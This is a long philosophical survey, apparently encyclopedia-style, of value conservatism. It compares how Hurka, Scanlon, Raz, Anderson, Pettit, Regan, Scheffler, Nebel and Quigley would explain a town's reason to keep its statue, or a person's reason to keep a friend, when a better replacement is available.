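Suppose a certain amount of happiness counts for 8 from your point of view if it belongs to a stranger and 16 if it belongs to your friend. Hurka suggests, as an illustration, that an attitude might have a quarter of its object's value. Your concern for your friend's happiness is then worth 4, and one stranger's equal concern for another's is worth 2. If only friendships counted, you should not give up yours so that one pair of strangers could have one just as good, but you should do it for three pairs. But betraying your friend is likely to make her unhappy too. If she loses all 16, the total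 loss from your point of view is 20, and more than ten new friendships between strangers would be needed to make up for it, assuming they brought no other benefits. Hurka also allows that your own attitudes may have extra value from your point of view just because they are yours, which would raise the number needed further.

A friendship you might form in the future is also worth less to you now than one you already have, because you and the other person have no history yet. Hurka says people can still reasonably leave an unsatisfactory relationship in the hope of a sufficiently better one. This view is close to a conservative's attitude to replacement, and Hurka reaches it using only teleological premises.

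Scanlon could object that loyalty rules out some acts, such as lying to a friend, even when they would do her the most good. Hurka replies that a teleologist can accept a constraint against lying, say that lying to a friend is worse than lying to a stranger, and treat a person's special reluctance to lie to her friends as one more good attitude to promote. Scanlon can't object to this, since he agreed that teleologists may accept constraints that don't rest on value.

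Another possible objection is that Hurka has the explanation backwards, because reasons to help a friend should follow from the value of the friendship. Hurka finds that idea "obnoxious", because a true friend wants to relieve your pain, and she would be a worse friend if she were thinking mainly about expressing her friendship. This is a good point about motives, but it may not apply to Scanlon. On Scanlon's more recent account, someone who keeps a friend's secret at some risk to herself does so because he is her friend, not for the sake of having or expressing a friendship. Hurka says something similar in a footnote, where he writes that a person who cares more about your pain than about a stranger's must think of it as the pain of someone with whom she shares a history.

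So Hurka can explain why Ann should not betray Ben, but he says that the teleological conception may well be false. To test it, he considers only friendships among strangers. Some people would say that it is wrong to destroy one such friendship to bring about several others. You have no history with any of these people, so none of the friendships has extra value from your point of view. If destroying one is still wrong, the explanation may be that the value of friendship demands respect, "which means not destroying it even for the sake of greater values". On one version of that view, we have a reason to promote a value and a separate, stronger reason not to destroy it. If knowledge is valuable, for example, we have some reason to tell people useful things and a stronger reason not to lie to them.

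Hurka thinks we can't use friendship to decide whether this view is correct. If values are only to be promoted, being a friend consists in promoting what is good in your friend's life and observing any independent constraints. If values are also to be respected, being a friend includes respecting them. So we have to settle the general question about values first.

The strangers' friendship is like the statue that nobody in the town especially loves. Shared history could explain why a bride should keep her wedding dress, so a teleologist could appeal to it to account for something very like Cohen's personal value. But it can't explain why anyone should spare something they have no history with.

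### Ranking outcomes from a point of view

Hurka's use of agent-relative value is an example of what philosophers call consequentialising. They take a duty that seems to conflict with promoting the best outcome and restate it as a ranking of outcomes. Suppose Ann ought to keep her promise even if breaking it would prevent Ben and Carla from breaking theirs. If broken promises are equally bad whoever breaks them, one is better than two, so Ann would produce the better outcome by breaking hers. But we can say that, from Ann's point of view, it is worse for her to break a promise than for two other people to break theirs. By that ranking, she chooses the best outcome when she keeps her promise.

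The strategy depends on a distinction that Korsgaard explains with the example of happiness. If each agent has a reason to promote her own happiness, you have a reason to promote yours and I have a reason to promote mine, but neither of us has a reason to promote the other's. If each agent has a reason to promote anyone's happiness, we both have a reason to promote both. Consequentialisers use the first kind of reason. Ann has a special reason to avoid her own promise-breaking, and Ben has one to avoid his. For the ranking to rule out Ann's breaking one promise today in order to break fewer next year, it must also be relative to a time.

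The town could do the same with its statue by ranking "we melted the old statue and have one worth 12" below "we kept the one worth 10". This has an advantage over the additional 3 that Bader considered, which the new statue would also get once it existed. A mark against the town for destroying the old statue remains after the new one arrives, and the town can go on regretting what it did.

The ranking also allows a town to keep its statue while accepting that it is never right to choose a worse outcome over a better one. Olson's *Buck-Passing and the Consequentialism/Deontology Distinction* reports that the philosopher Philippa Foot traced the appeal of consequentialism to this idea.

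But the town has lost the usual reason for caring about rankings. Value-maximisers start with a claim about which outcome is better, which they think anyone can assess, and derive from it what people ought to do. The town first decided that it ought not to melt the statue and then ranked the outcomes to match, so the ranking can't be its reason for keeping the statue. A neighbouring town, which would melt nothing, might rank the same two outcomes the other way, and then the two towns would have no single best outcome to aim at. The mark is also against the town's own conduct, so it concerns what the town does and not what happens to the statue. Cohen complained that the maximiser overlooks the statue and cares only about its value, but a town that cared mainly about not having been the one to melt it would overlook the statue too.

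Olson shows that buck-passers can do this rewriting almost by definition. Suppose we ought not to kill one person to save two others from being killed. On a buck-passing account, being the better of two states of affairs just is being the one we ought to choose or prefer, so the outcome in which we don't kill is better. A. C. Ewing, who held a similar account in the 1940s, saw that this makes it necessarily true that we should do the best we can. In Olson's telling, Ewing regarded this as a Pyrrhic victory for consequentialists, because they wanted to derive what we ought to do from what is good, and this account derives what is good from what we ought to do. We also still need to know why killing the one is wrong.

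Hurka's proposal is better than a ranking that merely records a verdict, because he offers an independent basis for the extra value of a friend's happiness. One could dispute that basis by finding friends without a shared history. The town has offered no such basis. If every duty can be expressed as a ranking, the fact that conservatism can be expressed that way is no evidence for or against it.

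### From the excellence of a thing to reasons for keeping it

Scanlon holds that promotion is only one way to respond to value. Suppose a sculptor shows a town drawings of a magnificent statue. For a teleologist, the statue's magnificence is already a reason to make it, and the town need only ask what it would cost and what else the town could do. On Scanlon's view, the town must also ask what the statue's magnificence gives it reason to do. It may have reason to commission the statue, or only to admire the drawings and be pleased if someone else casts it. So if Scanlon is right, the fact that something would be excellent doesn't by itself show that we have reason to bring it about, though there may be a good argument for doing so in a particular case, as there often is for making a new friend.

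Scanlon's distinction gives less support for keeping a statue that already exists, because many of the responses to value he lists don't require keeping anything. People still admire the Colossus of Rhodes, which an earthquake toppled more than two thousand years ago. A town could admire its statue, photograph it, teach its children about the sculptor and then melt it. The town would have responded to the statue's value in several appropriate ways, so if melting it was wrong, we would need to know which other response the town had failed to give.

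Friendship can't settle whether we should keep a valuable thing when we could replace it with something better, because loyalty to a friend depends on a relationship with a particular person. Cohen thought that we owe valuable things some loyalty too, but someone who values a good hammer owes it none and may replace it as soon as she finds a better one. To use Scanlon's argument, a conservative would have to show that statues are more like friends than like hammers in this respect, even when nobody is attached to them.

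One difference favours existing things. Nobody can betray a friend she never made or protect a statue that no one has cast. If the value of statues calls for protection, then the town owes protection to the old statue and can't yet owe it to the new one. But that condition needs defending. Scanlon observes in his 1998 book that many people think we have reason not to flood the Grand Canyon or destroy the rainforests simply because these things are valuable and ought to be preserved. He says an account of right and wrong can't settle whether these people are correct, and that the question belongs to the broader study of reasons and value. A conservative needs a positive argument that they are correct, which Joseph Raz tries to supply with a general duty to respect what is valuable.

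## Raz and Anderson on respecting value

In Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, the prince tends a rose he believes is the only one in the world, and he cries when he finds a garden full of roses just like it. He recovers when he learns that his rose matters more to him than the others because he has watered it, sheltered it and killed its caterpillars. Raz (2001), in *Value, Respect, and Attachment*, uses the story to separate two things people might mean when they say something matters.

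The roses in the garden are beautiful no matter who looks at them, so they have what Raz calls impersonal value. They have no personal meaning for the prince, because personal meaning comes from attachments. Raz says you would not help a depressed person by pointing out the beauty of nature, the great art in museums and the many lovers in the world. That person doesn't doubt that the world contains valuable things, but none of them has a place in his life.

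Cohen thought a thing could have personal value even if it was worth little otherwise. Raz is stricter and holds that an attachment is generally worth having only if its object is worthy. But he also thinks some duties rest on impersonal value alone. A conservative needs such duties to argue for keeping a statue that nobody in the town especially loves.

### Acknowledging, preserving and engaging

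Raz divides responses to value into three stages, which Matthes (2013) discusses at length in *Engaging with the Past*. The first is acknowledging a thing's value in thought, the second is protecting and preserving it, or at least not destroying it, and the third is engaging with it in a suitable way, such as by listening to music or spending time with a friend. The first two stages together make up respect. In a later reply to critics, *On Respect, Authority & Neutrality*, Raz (2010) reduces the scheme to two kinds of reason, reasons to engage with value and reasons to respect it.

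Everyone has reason to respect a valuable thing, including people who dislike it, because the reason for respect is simply that the thing is valuable. Engagement depends on much else, such as a person's tastes, abilities and circumstances. In an interview with Marshall, *from normativity to responsibility etc*, Raz denies that failing to engage with something shows a lack of respect for it. Someone with strong legs and weak arms will prefer some sports to others without thinking the others inferior. Someone who gets anxious about making decisions alone can turn down a job that requires it and still think the job is a good one.

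Nobody has time to engage with more than a tiny part of what is valuable, but almost any way of life allows us to leave most of it undamaged. Raz adds that we could not form attachments at all without some of the duties based on impersonal value. He is thinking mainly of respect for people, but something similar is true of objects, since nobody can come to love a painting that someone has already burned.

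Suppose Dan, who is bored by opera, inherits the only surviving score of a good one. On Raz's view, he must admit that the opera may be good even though he doesn't enjoy it, and he has a reason not to burn the score. He doesn't have to learn Italian or sit through a performance. The reason is only pro tanto, so he may burn the score if he is snowed in and has nothing else to burn, but he has no excuse for burning it if a library would collect it for free.

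Now suppose a composer who has no other paper wants to scrape the ink off Dan's score and write a better opera on it. Dan has a reason to refuse, and no matching duty to respect an opera that doesn't exist yet. Value conservatives want this asymmetry, and Nebel lists Raz among the philosophers whose work suggests a general conservatism about value. But Dan can't tell from the stages how strong his reason is, or whether a good enough new opera would outweigh it.

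They allow some destruction. In a footnote that Matthes quotes, Raz says the reason to preserve a thing gives way to reasons for engaging with its value or using it appropriately. Drinking a bottle of fine wine destroys it, but keeping it until it turned to vinegar wouldn't show it more respect. The town can't justify melting its statue this way, because melting a statue isn't a way of appreciating it.

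### Is there any point in preserving what nobody can enjoy?

Raz calls reasons of respect "more basic and categorical" than reasons of engagement. Matthes thinks this order of explanation is backwards and argues that there is reason to preserve a valuable thing only if, and because, someone can engage with it now or in the future.

Matthes imagines someone who puts the *Mona Lisa* in a lightless vault three miles underground, where robots keep the humidity perfect and restore the colours, and makes sure that nobody will ever see it again. This preserves the painting, but it seems a poor way to respect it. If we knew that a Picasso would fall apart tonight whatever we did, we would still have reason to look at it today. So engaging with an object can have a point even when we can't preserve it, but Matthes sees no point in preserving something if nobody can engage with it. He finds support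 in Raz, who wrote that if nobody can appreciate objects of value, they may exist and be valuable, "but there is not much point to that".

The vault example is persuasive, but it may not show that there is no reason at all to preserve the painting. Someone who had to choose between sealing it up for ever and burning it might still think that burning it was worse. Environmental philosophers often ask a similar question about the last person alive, who could smash things for fun knowing that nobody would ever miss them. On Matthes's view, the value of a statue would give this person no reason to spare it. Many people disagree, though they may just be reacting to the kind of person who would smash it.

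If the only reason to keep the town's statue is that people can look at it, study it and argue about it, they can do the same with a new one and may get more out of it. Matthes could reply that engagement has to respond to the specific ways a thing is valuable, so the town would lose something that only the old statue offers. But the new statue would also offer something unique. A conservative therefore does better with Raz's claim that respect is basic, even though Matthes offers more of an explanation.

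### Anderson's modes of valuing

Raz asks for the same minimum of respect for everything valuable. Elizabeth Anderson puts more emphasis on variety. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), she holds that goods differ in how we should value them as well as in how much. We love our children, respect strangers, admire a great performance and use a hammer. Each of these is a mode of valuing, with its own standards for what to notice, feel and do. To use a thing, in her sense, is to treat it as serving one's own purposes, which is fine for a hammer but a mistake for a person, however useful one thinks that person is.

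Anderson also thinks that we value people, animals and things first, and that states of affairs matter because of them. If your friend is ill, her recovery is a state of affairs that you want because you care about her. In *Respecting Value*, Kalderon (2006) raises a related question about Kant's claim that persons are ends in themselves: how could people be ends, if ends are states of affairs that we bring about by acting? Anderson can answer that a person is an end because we act for her sake, which doesn't require her to be something we produce.

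On this view, acting rationally means expressing appropriate attitudes towards people and things, and good results matter as part of that. One of Anderson's best-known cases is commercial surrogacy, in which a couple pays a woman to bear a child and give up her parental rights. Anderson believes parents hold their rights in trust and should exercise them for the child's benefit. A surrogate who gives up her rights for money treats them as property she can sell, and to that extent she and the couple treat the child as a commodity. Anderson thinks this is objectionable even if the child goes to a loving home, because the transaction applies market standards to something that calls for parental love.

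This may be unfair to the people involved. The couple may want this child and no other, and the surrogate may be fond of both the child and the couple. Anderson has to reply that what an act expresses depends on the social norms that govern it and not only on the private feelings of those who do it. This is plausible, since a man who leaves his father's body out with the rubbish shows contempt even if he is thinking loving thoughts. But norms differ from place to place. At the Ise shrine in Japan, it is traditional to rebuild the main buildings every twenty years and take down the old ones, and worshippers don't see this as an insult to the old buildings.

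On Anderson's view, a town is wrong to regard its statue as mere bronze, because it is then merely using the statue. It is less clear that a town is wrong, on her view, if it admires the statue, holds a farewell ceremony and then melts it down for a better one. To show that it is, a conservative would have to show that properly admiring a statue includes refusing to trade it for a better one, as loving a child obviously does.

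In *The Priority of Respect*, Stith (2004) thinks that respect treats persons as irreplaceable individuals, whereas we destroy and replace things all the time. He warns that applying the word "value" to persons can make it look acceptable to destroy and replace them too. This is an objection to Raz, who says we should respect what has value for the value it has. It is equally a problem for conservatives about statues. If respect belongs specially to persons, then our horror at replacing a child is no evidence about whether we may replace a bronze. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people now extend moral respect to other living things and the natural environment, but that philosophers have not agreed on what respect is or what its proper objects are.

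### Pettit on honouring and promoting

In *Consequentialism* (1991), Philip Pettit distinguishes promoting a value from honouring it. Honouring a value means exemplifying it in one's own conduct, even if there is less of it in the world as a result. A teacher who values free discussion honours it by never silencing a student, though she might promote it better by silencing one student who intimidates the rest.

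Raz's respect and Anderson's modes of valuing other than use both look more like honouring value than promoting it. Pettit, a consequentialist, asks those who think we should honour values without promoting them why, if it is good to honour a value, they should not want people to honour it as widely as possible. Suppose a scrap dealer will melt five statues in neighbouring towns unless this town melts its own statue. If the town refuses, it avoids destroying a statue itself, but the dealer melts five. It seems strange for people who care about statues to prefer that outcome.

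They can't avoid the problem by saying they are concerned only with right and wrong and not with what is good. *Value Theory* (2014) points out that some duties that compete with promoting the good also depend on claims about what is good. For example, some people think the intrinsic value of life explains why it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save five. They need to explain why a value that all six lives have would make it wrong to save the larger number.

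Anderson could say that Pettit has misdescribed what the town cares about. The town cares about statues, not about a state of affairs in which people honour statues as much as possible. That is a good answer to the charge that the town cares mainly about its own clean hands, but it doesn't settle what to do, because a town that cares about statues should presumably care about the other five as well.

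A better answer is that destroying a thing is worse than failing to stop someone else from destroying one. If so, the town can honour its statue by leaving it alone and still do everything else it can to save the other five. This answer is harder for Raz to give, because his second stage includes protecting valuable things as well as not harming them. The town therefore seems to have one reason to preserve its own statue and five to preserve the others. Raz would need a further argument that the duty not to destroy is stricter than the duty to protect.

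Even if Pettit wins this argument, it wouldn't follow that the town should replace its statue with a better one. Someone who wanted people to preserve valuable things as widely as possible would try to minimise their destruction, and melting the old statue to make a better one adds one act of destruction without preventing any. This would be a consequentialist conservatism, which might allow melting one statue to save five but not melting one worth 10 to get one worth 12. The maximiser's conclusion follows only if we should promote the total amount of value, which Raz and Anderson deny.

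### Regan's objection to Raz

Donald Regan defends that assumption. He follows Moore, who took questions about the good to be questions about what ought to exist for its own sake, as Darwall explains in *Moore, Normativity, and Intrinsic Value*. Regan admits in *How to Be a Moorean* (2003) that people now ridicule Moore's most characteristic doctrines more often than they defend them.

Regan (2004), in *Why Am I My Brother's Keeper?*, criticizes Raz's remark that morality "is thought to be concerned with" advancing the well-being of individuals. Regan agrees that each of us should be concerned, for its own sake, with what happens in other people's lives, but he asks why. According to Scanlon, Regan answers that the only explanation is that what happens in a person's life can be impartially good or bad, and so make the world better or worse.

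Many people would add that we should care about what happens to a person because the person matters. Regan doesn't find this in his own case. He says that much of what goes on in his life has intrinsic value, and that this affects how others should treat him. But the idea that these facts depend on or show his "personal 'worth'", he writes, "is what escapes me".

If Regan is right that a person is a place where valuable things happen, with no further worth for the maximiser to overlook, then Cohen's complaint about treating valuable things as vessels is much weaker. Matthes quotes a 1986 essay in which Regan says that any moral agent has a moral reason to try to create something intrinsically valuable, or to preserve it if it already exists. Regan states this as a single reason, and nothing in it favours preserving over creating. Apart from side effects, it is hard to see what objection he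 could have to ending one good life to make room for a slightly better one.

Scanlon disputes the explanation. Calling your neighbour's pain impartially bad might just mean that other people have reason to care about it, but then its badness wouldn't explain why they have that reason. For Regan's account to explain anything, goodness and badness must themselves provide reasons, and Scanlon's buck-passing account generally denies that they do. Scanlon also finds Regan's description of goodness as "to-be-promotedness" too narrow. These replies weaken Regan's argument but don't show that persons have the worth Regan failed to find.

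Theunissen's account of human value doesn't require a worth of that kind. She argues that human beings are valuable because they are valuers. They have final ends that give point to what they do, and can therefore be good for themselves. On this view, Regan may have been looking for the wrong thing, since a person's value is a relation in which she stands to herself rather than an inner quality that one might or might not notice.

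Regan would probably answer that being good for oneself matters only if something good comes of it, which brings back his own view. It is not obvious how to settle this. But most people who lose a friend don't think they are mourning a series of valuable events, and it counts against Regan's position that he has to regard them as confused about their own grief. Theunissen's reply doesn't extend to statues, however. A statue has no ends and can't be good for itself, so anyone who wants to respect one as Raz recommends needs another reason.

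### When respecting one thing means destroying another

Suppose restorers discover a medieval wall painting underneath a baroque one. The medieval painting is rotting, and they can save it only by removing the baroque one. Both paintings already exist and are valuable. On Raz's view, the restorers have a reason to preserve each. On Anderson's view, they should treat neither as mere plaster, but they could remove the baroque painting with care and regret, or leave it in place with equal regret about the medieval one. Either choice could express a proper appreciation of both.

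A maximiser has a rule, which is to save the more valuable painting, although it may be very hard to apply. Raz and Anderson don't replace it with another rule, and Raz's omission is deliberate. Scanlon credits him with the point that a reason has no fixed weight, so the same consideration can be conclusive in one situation and not in another. Raz also thinks that some valuable things are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. If the lower painting were by Giotto and the upper one by a mediocre follower of Tiepolo, nearly everyone would remove the upper one. But neither Raz nor Anderson says how much better the lower painting must be to justify removing the upper one.

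## Three accounts of why we have reason to preserve

Raz and Anderson describe several ways for a town to respond to its statue besides producing more value, but they don't explain why the town should keep the statue when a better one could replace it. Nebel compares three principles that might explain this.

- *Existential conservatism*: if a thing exists and has final value, we have reason to preserve it.
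- *Attitudinal conservatism*: if we value a thing that is worth valuing, we have reason to preserve it.
- *Object-affecting conservatism*: if a thing is worth caring about for its own sake, we have reason to preserve it when, and because, its preservation is good for it.

Each principle gives a pro tanto reason to preserve a thing, even when something at least as good could replace it. Cohen holds existential conservatism, Samuel Scheffler defends attitudinal conservatism in *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), and Nebel proposes object-affecting conservatism.

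If nobody especially loves the town's statue, existential conservatism still gives the town a reason to keep it, but attitudinal conservatism does not. Object-affecting conservatism gives the town a reason only if melting the statue would be bad for the statue itself, and it is odd to have to decide whether it would be.

### Existence as the ground

Cohen defended existential conservatism by saying that we should care about the bearers of value, but people can care about them without favouring the ones that already exist. Quigley recounts Scheffler's example of Jill, a painter who wants to make new works. She doesn't care about maximising the amount of art in the world and isn't much interested in preserving it. Quigley adds that Jill might even destroy one of her paintings to make another that she knows will be worse, so she is neither a maximiser nor a conservative.

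Existential conservatism also seems to give us reason to preserve too much. Cohen's exception for things that by their nature don't last might apply to sandcastles, but Nebel thinks we would have no reason to make a sandcastle last for ever even if we could. Perhaps a permanent sandcastle would be less valuable, because part of its charm is that the tide will take it. Nebel replies that if we let the sandcastle go for that reason, we care about its value more than about the sandcastle, which is the mistake Cohen warned against. Cohen could answer that a permanent sandcastle would no longer be the same sort of thing, just as All Souls would not be with a glass tower in its quad. This answer is fairly plausible for a sandcastle under glass, but less so for one that stands a week longer than usual.

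Pleasure is a harder case for Cohen. The feeling of having your back scratched is good for its own sake, so it has final value. But if the person scratching could move to a slightly better spot, you would have no reason to preserve the first sensation. Nebel limits the example to bare sensations, because pleasure in something valuable is different. Parents would not want their delight in a child's achievements to be suddenly replaced by a greater pleasure in a good dinner. Cohen could exempt bare sensations too, but he would then have to explain why statues are different. He couldn't do so by appealing to existence and final value, since sensations have both.

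Nebel's other difficulty is that existential conservatism gives us no reason to recover valuable things we have lost. Suppose we find what looks like a copy of the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, then discover that the medieval philosopher Averroes wrote it. The fake has final value too, so existential conservatism would give us a reason to keep it even if we could somehow get Aristotle's book back by destroying it. Nebel thinks our loyalty should lie with the original. He makes the same point about an All Souls that has admitted undergraduates, hosted kindergarten birthday parties and become a Christian rock label. Cohen would surely want to reverse these changes, but his principle favours whatever exists now.

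According to Quigley, Cohen accepted that his view had this consequence and regarded it as a shortcoming. Quigley also notices that the examples are flawed, because the fake and the record label seem less valuable than what they replaced, so a maximiser would restore the originals too. A proper test needs a replacement that is as good as the original or slightly better. If someone would still want the old All Souls back in that case, neither maximising nor existential conservatism explains their attitude.

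### Valuing, attachment and acquaintance

Scheffler distinguishes valuing something from believing that it is valuable. Most of us believe that many things are valuable but value only a few of them. Someone who values a rug that has been in her family for generations believes it is a good rug, but she would also be upset if moths got into it, and she sees reasons to look after it that she doesn't see for equally fine rugs in other people's houses.

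This gives him an argument for favouring what already exists:

1. Valuing a thing involves attachment to it.
2. Attachment requires acquaintance.
3. Nobody can be acquainted, in the relevant way, with something that has never existed.
4. So nobody can now value a possible replacement in the way they value the thing they have.
5. Valuing something worthy gives a person reasons to preserve it, and a possible replacement gives no matching reasons.

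A couple can't love a child they have not conceived as they love the child they already have, even if they are sure they would love the new one just as much. Scheffler doesn't need to say that existing things get extra value, so he avoids Bader's problem, which is that the new statue would get the same extra value once it exists.

Attitudinal conservatism also deals better with the cases that trouble Cohen. If we value a chalk drawing partly because the rain will wash it away, we needn't see any reason to keep it for ever. We enjoy bare sensations but don't get attached to them. If anything, we are attached to kinds of pleasure. Nebel observes that it would be regrettable if people lost the capacity for sexual pleasure, even if they became better at enjoying intellectual pleasures. The fellows of All Souls would still be attached to the old college and not yet to the new one. If they came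 to love the new one over the years, their reason to restore the old one would fade, which seems right.

But attitudinal conservatism leaves out many of our reasons to preserve things. Nebel says he doesn't value opera, Christianity, Slavic literature or your children, yet he has some reason to preserve them. He thinks this reason is not fully explained by the harm their loss would do to the people who value them. Suppose Eva loves her old piano, and it is about to roll off a removal van. If it is wrecked, she will buy another and come to love that one more, and even counting her grief, she will be very slightly better off. A passer-by who could easily stop the piano should still do so, and the reason can't be that its loss would be worse for Eva overall.

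Scheffler has a decent answer, which is that the passer-by can stop the piano out of respect for what Eva cares about now. Respecting someone's attachments is different from making her life go as well as possible. For example, we don't think a friend may quietly break up a marriage just because both partners would be a little happier with other people.

This answer doesn't explain why we should preserve things that nobody is attached to. Examples are a great painting that everyone who has seen it considers worthless, and a planet more beautiful than any we know that no one has ever observed. Nebel thinks we would have reason not to let such things perish, even if their destruction made way for more beautiful ones. Scheffler might say that people ought to value the painting, but he denies that we must care about every valuable thing, and his principle depends on what people actually value.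 The unseen planet is a harder case for him, because on his view nobody could value it.

The requirement of acquaintance also makes it hard to explain why people value parts of their heritage that disappeared before they were born. If they can't be attached to what no longer exists, perhaps they are attached to their thoughts of it. But people also have thoughts about the future. If a cherished memory of the old college is a reason to bring it back, a cherished plan for a new college would seem to be a reason to build it. That would threaten the asymmetry Scheffler wanted between existing and merely possible things.

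In a review of Scheffler's book, Greaves raises a more general doubt. Scheffler argues there that we should worry about future generations partly because we love humanity and value things that would vanish with it. Greaves replies that this largely describes what we already care about and leaves open why we should love humanity. Someone who wonders why she should keep her statue may be equally unsatisfied to hear that she is attached to it. Scheffler does require that the statue be worth valuing, but a better replacement would also meet that requirement.

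### Preserving a thing because that is good for it

Nebel agrees with Cohen that people are not vessels of value, and he traces the vessel picture to a mistaken idea of value. Moore treated goodness as a single property that many things share, like mass. Replacing one 3-gram object with another loses no mass. Similarly, if people were containers of goodness, replacing one person with another of equal value would lose no goodness.

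Nebel replaces this picture with two kinds of value. The first, which he calls status-value, belongs to anything worth caring about for its own sake. It is close to what Kantians mean when they say that people have dignity and not a price, and it isn't a quantity to increase. The second is a thing's good, which is what makes things go better or worse for it. This may come in amounts, but your good and mine are separate, and a gain for me doesn't restore what you lost. If a thing has status-value, we have some reason to want things to go well for it.

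We have reason to want something to flourish only if things can go well or badly for it and it is worth caring about for its own sake. Things can go well or badly for the Nazi Party, but we have no reason to want it to flourish because it isn't worth caring about for its own sake. Neither is pleasure. We want people to have pleasure for their sake, but we don't want things to go well for the pleasure itself.

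So far, this gives us reason to preserve a person whose continued life would be good for her, but it doesn't explain why we lack an equally strong reason to create someone else in her place. To explain that, Nebel relies on the premise that coming into existence can't be better for someone than never existing. Many philosophers accept this premise on other grounds. They usually argue that if existing were better for a person, never existing would have been worse for her, but if she had never existed, there would have been no one for it to be worse for.

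Killing a woman with forty happy years ahead of her to make room for a new person who would have forty-five would be very bad for her, whereas failing to create the new person would be bad for nobody. On Nebel's principle, we therefore have a reason to spare the woman for her own sake, but no reason of the same kind to create her replacement.

If we grant that statues also have a good, the same reasoning applies to the town. Melting the old statue is bad for it, but casting the new one doesn't benefit the new one. This also deals with Bader's complaint that the town should dread the exchange beforehand and welcome it afterwards. Once the new statue exists, the town has reason to care for it, but needn't be glad to have made it, because the statue is no better off than if nobody had made it.

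Nebel argues that it can be good for a person to go on existing even on the premise that existing is never better for her than not existing. He says we should compare whole lives. A woman who lives to eighty may have a better life than she would have had if she had died at forty, and we can make that comparison without saying how well off she is when dead. Similarly, he says that a friendship is better as a whole if it lasts longer.

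The premise itself is disputed. A woman who is glad to be alive may say that she is better off for having been born. Because she exists, this could be true of her, even though nobody could have complained if she had never been born. Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz have criticised the usual argument for the premise. Nebel has also criticised it in other work, but he still accepts its conclusion for a different reason. He suggests that the things that make a life worth living are good for a person only under a condition that entails her existence. Similarly, the fact that water is good for you if you are thirsty is no reason to make you thirsty.

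Nebel's argument depends heavily on the premise that being created can't benefit the one created. If it can, we must weigh what a new statue or person would gain against what the old one would lose, and the gain might outweigh the loss. Even if the premise is true, it removes only one reason for creating things. The new statue might give more pleasure to people who already exist, and Nebel's principle doesn't rule out that reason for casting it.

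The table compares the principles on the main test cases. Its second column gives Nebel's own judgements, which a reader may not share.

| Case | What seems right to Nebel | Existential | Attitudinal | Object-affecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sandcastle or pavement drawing that we could make last for ever | No reason to do so | Reason to do so | No reason, if we value it partly because it will vanish | No reason, if lasting for ever isn't good for it |
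| A bare sensory pleasure, when a better one is available | No reason to keep it | Reason to keep it | No reason, since we aren't attached to it | No reason, since we want pleasure for a person's sake |
| A fake second book of the *Poetics*, which we could exchange for Aristotle's | Reason to recover Aristotle's | Reason to keep the fake | Reason to recover Aristotle's, if we can be attached to a lost thing | Possibly a reason on each side |
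| A great work that nobody values | Reason to preserve it | Reason to preserve it | No reason | Reason, if the work has status-value and a good |
| A beautiful planet that nobody has visited | Reason to preserve it | Reason to preserve it | No reason | Reason, if the planet has status-value and a good |

### Can anything be good for a sculpture?

Nebel says that chipping a sculpture is bad for it and grinding it up is worse, and that dumping radioactive waste in an ecosystem is bad for it and bulldozing it is worse. People do talk this way, but they also say that rust is bad for nails, and they usually mean that a rusty nail is less useful to someone who wants a nail. A chipped sculpture is likewise a worse sculpture, but it doesn't follow that something bad has happened to the sculpture which we should regret on its behalf.

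Nebel mentions several theories that would allow this step, and prefers the broad ones but doesn't insist on them. Richard Kraut holds that things can be good for plants by keeping them healthy, and for artefacts by helping them serve their purpose. This works well enough for plants, since an oak grows and heals regardless of what anyone wants from it. But a statue's purpose comes from the people who made it or look at it. If its purpose is to delight passers-by, then whatever helps it delight them is good for the statue, and it is hard to see how we would be acting for the statue's sake.

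Judith Jarvis Thomson extends the idea to inanimate objects that are not artefacts, and says that what is good for them depends on what human beings want. This doesn't help with the unvisited planet, because if nobody has any wants concerning it, nothing can be good or bad for it. Object-affecting conservatism then gives no more reason to preserve it than attitudinal conservatism does. A general wish that beautiful places survive might be enough, but Scheffler could appeal to that wish too.

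Nebel suggests that what is good for an artwork might depend on what the artist intended, which would explain why a chalk drawing isn't better off lasting for ever. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his unpublished manuscripts, which included *The Trial*. If Kafka's intentions settled what was good for the novel, burning it would not have been bad for it, and few readers would accept that. Nebel also mentions the properties that make a work aesthetically valuable. These would give a better answer about *The Trial*, but then what is good for the work looks very close to what makes it a good work.

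The comparison of whole lives is also harder to apply to statues. Forty more years are good for a woman because of what she will do and enjoy in them. A bronze statue that lasts another century seems to gain only the extra time. Saying that the extra time is good for the statue comes close to assuming what the conservative set out to prove.

Nebel anticipates some of this. He offers his principle as a sufficient condition for having reason to preserve something, so there could be other reasons too. Someone who thinks only people and animals have a good could combine his principle with Scheffler's, or might conclude that nothing justifies our conservatism about statues. Object-affecting conservatism is still more convincing about people than about statues, and it gives the town little reason to keep a statue that nobody loves.

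### Attachment to what was, what might be and what is worth nothing

Quigley thinks it is a mistake to look for a reason to preserve unloved statues and distant planets. Cohen said that every sane person is somewhat conservative, but hardly any sane person worries about unobserved planets. Quigley points out that many people happily eat factory-farmed pigs and cows, which have a far stronger claim to status-value than paintings do. This is some evidence that sensitivity to status-value isn't what makes most people want to keep things, though it doesn't show that paintings lack status-value, just as it doesn't show that pigs do.

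His own account loosens Scheffler's by replacing acquaintance with familiarity, which comes in degrees and grows with time and attention. A person can become deeply familiar with a car by rebuilding its engine over a few weeks, while someone absorbed in her work might live in a house for years and hardly notice it. Familiarity can also outlast its object. You may still know your childhood home intimately after it is gone, which explains why we want to restore things we have recently lost and why the wish slowly fades.

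Nebel warned that if we count attachment to past things, we might also have to count attachment to things that have never existed. Quigley accepts this. Suppose a man has spent many years designing his dream home, down to the decor. It seems better to build him that house than a very different one of slightly greater value, even if we could reliably predict that he would eventually like the other house more. The man's attachment gives us the same kind of reason to create something that attachments usually give us to preserve things.

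This makes the account more coherent but less conservative. If a sculptor has dreamed for twenty years of the new statue she would cast from the bronze of the town's old one, and nobody cares much about the old statue, attachment gives us more reason to melt it than to keep it. Quigley would say that such cases are rare because real things are much easier to get to know than imagined ones.

Quigley also drops Scheffler's requirement that the object be worth valuing, or at least that we believe it is. Cohen was attached to an old pencil eraser that he didn't consider especially valuable. He had some reason to keep it rather than replace it with one that had a pretty little picture on it, and Quigley sees no difference in kind between this attachment and Cohen's attachment to All Souls. People can become attached even to unjust laws. Quigley thinks they are wrong to resist reform, but that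 losing what they are used to still harms them, and that this harm has some weight.

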